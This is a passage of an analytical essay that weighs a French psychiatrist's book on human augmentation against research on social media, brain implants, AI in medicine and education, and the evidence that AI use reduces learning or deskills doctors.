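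If all three hold up, they would show that constant connection harms some young people, but not that it does so by making their minds more powerful. Gaillard counts this harm as a downside of weak hybridisation.

Gaillard has less evidence about AI. He told Premer that people "augmented by AI" are already beginning to show mental overload, more cognitive fatigue and a kind of existential vertigo at the power of the machine. He cites no study, so this seems to be a clinician's impression. It is plausible, because people who supervise AI have to keep checking work that arrives faster than anyone can read it. But being tired at the end of the day is far from an epidemic of mental disorders, and workers also got tired doing the tasks that AI now does for them.

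Godfroid (2020), another psychiatrist, describes a more concrete case, that of people with diabetes who have a sensor under the skin that continuously measures their blood sugar and sends the reading to their phone. Some check it constantly and develop obsessive or hypochondriac anxiety, or something like an addiction. Godfroid gives this as a clinical observation, without saying how common it is. This is real hybridisation, and it causes psychiatric harm in an ordinary way, by giving worried people a number to worry about.

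Cases like this support one part of Gaillard's prediction, that people will differ in how well they bear augmentation. Most people can live with a sensor, but some can't. It is less clear that this will exclude more people than lack of money will. In the 2024 study of creative jobs, people whose parents were in the richest quarter were more than seven times as likely to have such a job as people whose parents were in the poorest quarter. The differences between the siblings of bipolar patients and everyone else were small by comparison. A creative job is not an augmentation, but the study allows this comparison because researchers measured both family money and psychiatric vulnerability in the family.

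Gaillard wants governments to encourage young people to wean themselves off social media, and perhaps to ban it below the age of 15 or 16. He compares this with the way part of the population in rich countries learned to eat better and exercise more. He also thinks schools adopted screens too hastily, and points to Sweden, which is now reversing course. None of this depends on his theory about the brain. A government could reasonably act on the weaker claim that heavy use harms some teenagers, provided it also considered what others would lose, such as contact with friends they rarely see. But if tolerance varies between people as much as he expects, an age limit would restrict many teenagers who would have been fine and do nothing for vulnerable adults.

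## Prosthesis, rival or cause of lost skill

Gaillard wants young people to spend less time on social media, but he does not recommend the same for AI. He expects doctors to use it every day. He thinks treating AI as a rival misses the main point, and he accepts it as a prosthesis for people who have learned enough to use it well. By November 2026, he was naming lost skill as the first of AI's dangers.

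### Musk, Alexandre and the race with machines

According to Ory, Elon Musk is the first person *L'Homme augmenté* names after its introduction. Musk made the case for Neuralink in a 2018 interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*. He expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin", and compared people to gorillas and chimpanzees, which ended up in shrinking forests and zoos after humans became much cleverer than other primates. He proposed "symbiosis" with AI through a chip and fine wires in the skull. He thought this was about a decade away, and hoped it would stop governments and large corporations from keeping superior intelligence to themselves.

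Musk also says that phones and computers already form an extra layer of human thought, which is close to Gaillard's weak hybridisation. Musk wants an implant as well because of its speed. In PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says his brainchip patients will soon 'outperform a pro gamer'*, he describes humans' slow "data rate" as a possible barrier between them and AI.

But a faster connection only speeds up the flow of information in and out of the brain. If the machine reasons better than its user, the user will only receive its conclusions sooner. Musk's worry about who controls AI is more persuasive, but cheap access to AI on an ordinary phone would spread its benefits much more widely than brain surgery would.

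Laurent Alexandre, who trained as a surgeon and founded the health website Doctissimo, made a similar case to French readers in *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences", 2017). He argues that once machines supply intelligence almost for free, people of ordinary ability will struggle to compete, and existing schools won't be able to help them. He expects embryo selection or brain implants to make later generations cleverer. In *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop Studying", 2025), he and the essayist Olivier Babeau take a position almost opposite to Gaillard's advice, arguing that AI has taken away much of the value of conventional degrees.

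The older opinion piece on Neuralink in Le Quotidien du Médecin took competition from AI seriously. It argued that deep learning already beat specialists at recognising some diseases on scans and skin, and that psychiatry would face the same competition. It said that people easily become attached to avatars, and cited a study in which an algorithm used brain scans to tell which patients had attempted suicide, with 94% accuracy. That result rested on 17 patients, and the researchers retracted the study in 2023 after critics showed that the method was overfitted, meaning that it had picked up chance patterns in a small sample.

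Gaillard now puts less weight on competition. He thinks transformation matters more than replacement, though he warned Premer that the change won't always be for the better. That view is reasonable for people who keep their jobs, but a translator whose clients have switched to AI has lost an income without hybridising with anything.

By late 2026, it had also become harder to treat replacement as the smaller issue. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, with the length doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve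 software and have answers that a computer can check, so the figure doesn't apply directly to nursing or teaching.

OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company estimates that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The researchers still have jobs, but they now also assign work and check it, which is what Gaillard means by transformation. But Gaillard has given no reason why the agents' share should stop rising, and if it keeps rising, transformation may turn out to be a stage on the way to replacement.

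### A body, not a soul

Gaillard draws on psychiatry to argue that people and AI will remain different. Ory quotes the book's claim that AI's problem is "not the absence of a soul but the absence of a body". The Futuribles review helps explain this claim. Gaillard sees mental disorders as imbalances between reason and emotion, and thinks creativity needs emotion, which AI lacks. He says its poems and music therefore leave people unmoved. He also likens its false statements to the hallucinations of schizophrenia, in which thought and feeling are disconnected.

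The comparison with schizophrenia is more of an image than an explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler account. Training and testing reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know", so models learn to guess. The claim about poems has not held up well either. Porter and Machery (*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, 2024) found that readers couldn't reliably tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets, and rated ChatGPT's higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. These readers were not experts, and liking a poem is not the same as being moved by it, but the result suggests that a text can affect readers without any feeling behind it.

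Gaillard also cites AI's lack of awareness to counter the fear that machines will take control. According to Futuribles, he compares AI to ants searching for food, which behave intelligently without knowing what they are doing. But ants can still strip a garden without knowing it, and Musk's argument depends on machines being more capable than people, not on their being aware.

The remark about the body makes most sense in medicine, where one person with a body examines another. It is also a more modest claim than one about souls, because engineers could in principle build a body.

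### What a doctor should know before using AI

According to the book's summary in Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense, a French military library's online catalogue, people will use AI as "an appendage of ourselves". Gaillard himself speaks of cognitive "prostheses" in his interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin. The word fits, except that an AI's errors can be harder to notice. People who wear glasses notice a bad lens at once without knowing any optics, but an AI's answer can be wrong and still look right to anyone who doesn't know something about the subject. It follows that doctors should learn medicine first, as Gaillard requires.

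He thinks French medical schools are failing to meet the condition, and blames multiple-choice exams. Students tick whatever is true without having to rank the possibilities or build an answer step by step, even though some causes of chest pain, for example, are far more urgent than others. Gaillard calls it a "cognitive aberration" to stop asking students to put their knowledge in order. He points out that even AI is put to use only after it has been trained.

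AI makes this complaint more pressing, since a chatbot can supply a list of true facts in seconds. Current models can also rank diagnoses by urgency, so Gaillard can't argue that only doctors can do this. His argument has to be that a doctor who has never ranked diagnoses can't tell when the machine has ranked them badly. He offers no data on the exams and leaves out advantages of multiple choice, such as consistent marking. He also criticizes France's new practical exams with simulated patients, which he considers costly and probably unfair, and admits that his preference for the old methods may be "a bit old school".

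Gaillard wants medical students to write proper case notes again, because writing up a patient forces them to decide what matters and in what order. He supports narrative medicine, which uses reading and writing to teach doctors to listen to patients' stories, but he sees the need for it as a sign of failure, because medical schools have selected students who lack this skill. He says novels would help and television series might too.

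Gaillard also sees benefits in the technology. He calls it fantastic that a second-year student can now hear every abnormal heart sound in a few clicks, whereas students once had to wait for a turn with the stethoscope on a ward round of 15 people. But he wants students to hear these sounds on the ward as well, where they can connect each one to a disease and to a person with a history.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and had no group working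 without AI. Still, the errors misled qualified doctors who had been taught to be sceptical, so knowledge, which is Gaillard's condition, looks necessary but not sufficient to protect a doctor from bad advice.

### Simulated empathy and Utah's prescriptions

Gaillard takes seriously the claim that machines now rival doctors in empathy. He grants that AI simulates empathy very convincingly, but says a good doctor does more by meeting patients and reconstructing their life stories.

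The evidence supports his concession. Ayers and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from an online forum and asked health professionals to rate replies from doctors and from ChatGPT without knowing which was which. The raters judged 45% of the chatbot's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers typing short answers to strangers, so the study doesn't test the kind of meeting Gaillard has in mind. Even in such a meeting, the doctor's advantage may not hold, because a chatbot that someone has confided in for two years may have more of their story than a doctor with 15 minutes.

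In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Santé mentale*, the interviewer says that 30% of French people, and 62% of those under 35, have asked an AI a psychological question. The psychiatrist Louis-Paul Astraud is surprised that the figure for the young isn't higher. He says that many of his patients apologise for consulting an AI, and that the danger is AI "without the doctor". Gaillard calls these patients "augmented patients", and thinks doctors must learn to put what the patients have found into context and rank it by importance.

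A pilot program in Utah goes further and removes the doctor from the visit. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has issued new prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

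The user here is the patient, who has learned no medicine, so the pilot doesn't meet Gaillard's condition in its simple form. The people who wrote the list and the physician who checks the results now supply the judgement he asks for. This seems sensible for acne creams, since a mistake will rarely do serious harm and many people wait a long time to see a dermatologist. But the AI is replacing a doctor at a narrow task rather than extending one. If it takes over most routine cases, young doctors will also have fewer easy patients from whom to learn how to judge the hard ones.

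### Gaillard's worry about lost skill

Gaillard co-chaired the commission on generative AI and vulnerabilities that reported to President Macron on 10 November 2026. In Blick's *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026), he told the news agency AFP that the first issue was "cognitive weakening". He said people don't acquire the skills they delegate to AI, which they do because it is attractive, and that this was a problem for everyone, not only the young.

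The commission had nine members and held 55 hearings. According to *Protéger sans empêcher*, by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), it found a growing "cognitive debt" among users who hand over part of their thinking, expression and decisions to AI tools. It also concluded that the tools bring opportunities that people must take up in the right conditions. CIANum's full report says that the benefits for education depend on how companies design the tools and how schools use them, and that the risks of delegation are greater for minors.

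Gaillard told Premer that pupils should do more written work in class, under supervision, and less at home. He also said that for a presentation, teachers should assess the stages of the pupil's thinking, because pupils too often leave the final result to an AI. Jourdin (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*, describes a similar concern in a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which treats cheating as a lesser problem than the risk that students will get used to delegating the effort that learning requires.

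Supervised work is the better of Gaillard's two proposals. It shows what pupils can do alone and gives them a reason to practise. Marking the stages of an essay is easier to get around, since an AI can produce a plan and rough drafts as readily as a finished essay. Marking the stages would work if pupils wrote the drafts in class or had to explain them aloud, but that takes a lot of teachers' time.

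### What the experiments found

To support its warning, the council cites MIT researchers as finding that using chatbots for writing reduces "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. In the experiment behind this figure, Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), 54 adults, mostly students, wrote short essays in 20 minutes while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. The signals from different parts of the brain were most strongly coupled in people writing unaided and least strongly in those using ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

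The memory result is striking but not surprising, because people remember little of what they didn't write. The weaker brain coupling during an easier task shows that people were doing something different, not that they had lost any ability, and "cognitive amplitude" is a misleading term for it.

A fourth session came closer to testing Gaillard's advice. Nine people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and nine who had been writing unaided were given it. Those who had started unaided, as Gaillard recommends, remembered their essays better and showed more widespread brain activity. But the groups were small, and both were returning to topics they had already written about. Kovanovic and Marrone (2025), in *MIT researchers say using ChatGPT can rot your brain*, add that the unaided writers had practised unaided writing three times and the ChatGPT users only once, so familiarity with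 the task could explain part of the difference. Stankovic and colleagues, in a published comment on the study, also criticise its analysis of the brain signals and inconsistencies in how it reports the results.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a far stronger test with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version, or with only their books and notes. They gave the tutoring version the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

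| Group | Score in practice, compared with books and notes | Score in the exam, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The plain chatbot harmed learning, and the pupils who used it didn't realise they had learned less. Teachers had gone over the topic with every class before the practice began, so in a sense these pupils had learned first, but the lesson didn't protect them because they still missed the practice. The tutoring version avoided this harm, but pupils who used it did far better during practice and no better in the exam.

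Adults with relevant experience can also learn less when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know, in a programming language they did. Those randomly given an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it scored 67%. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations scored much higher than people who had the assistant write the code, though this may be because more curious programmers asked more questions.

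There is also good evidence against making Gaillard's order a strict rule. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 physics students at Harvard learn one topic in a well-taught class and another from an AI tutor at home. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time, even though they were meeting the material for the first time. The researchers had designed the tutor to take students through each problem step by step, and they tested the students straight afterwards, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasted. Together, the trials support a slightly different rule from Gaillard's, that learners should do the difficult part themselves, whether they use AI before, during or after it.

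His rule also assumes that people who have learned a skill keep enough of it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 examinations, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards.

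A fall of six percentage points would mean missed growths that could later become cancers. However, the patients were not randomly assigned, and the clinics did many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or the patients healthier. Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, lower than before the AI was introduced. Since trials usually find that such systems raise the rate, something besides lost skill had probably changed.

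If even part of the fall was real, learning first is not enough. Gaillard believes that learning has a lasting effect even when the details are forgotten, which may be true of a broad understanding of medicine. But the skill of spotting a small growth on a moving image is more easily lost, and doctors who are meant to catch an AI's mistakes may need to keep doing some of the work without it. For example, the physician who samples Utah's acne prescriptions each week should probably keep seeing acne patients.
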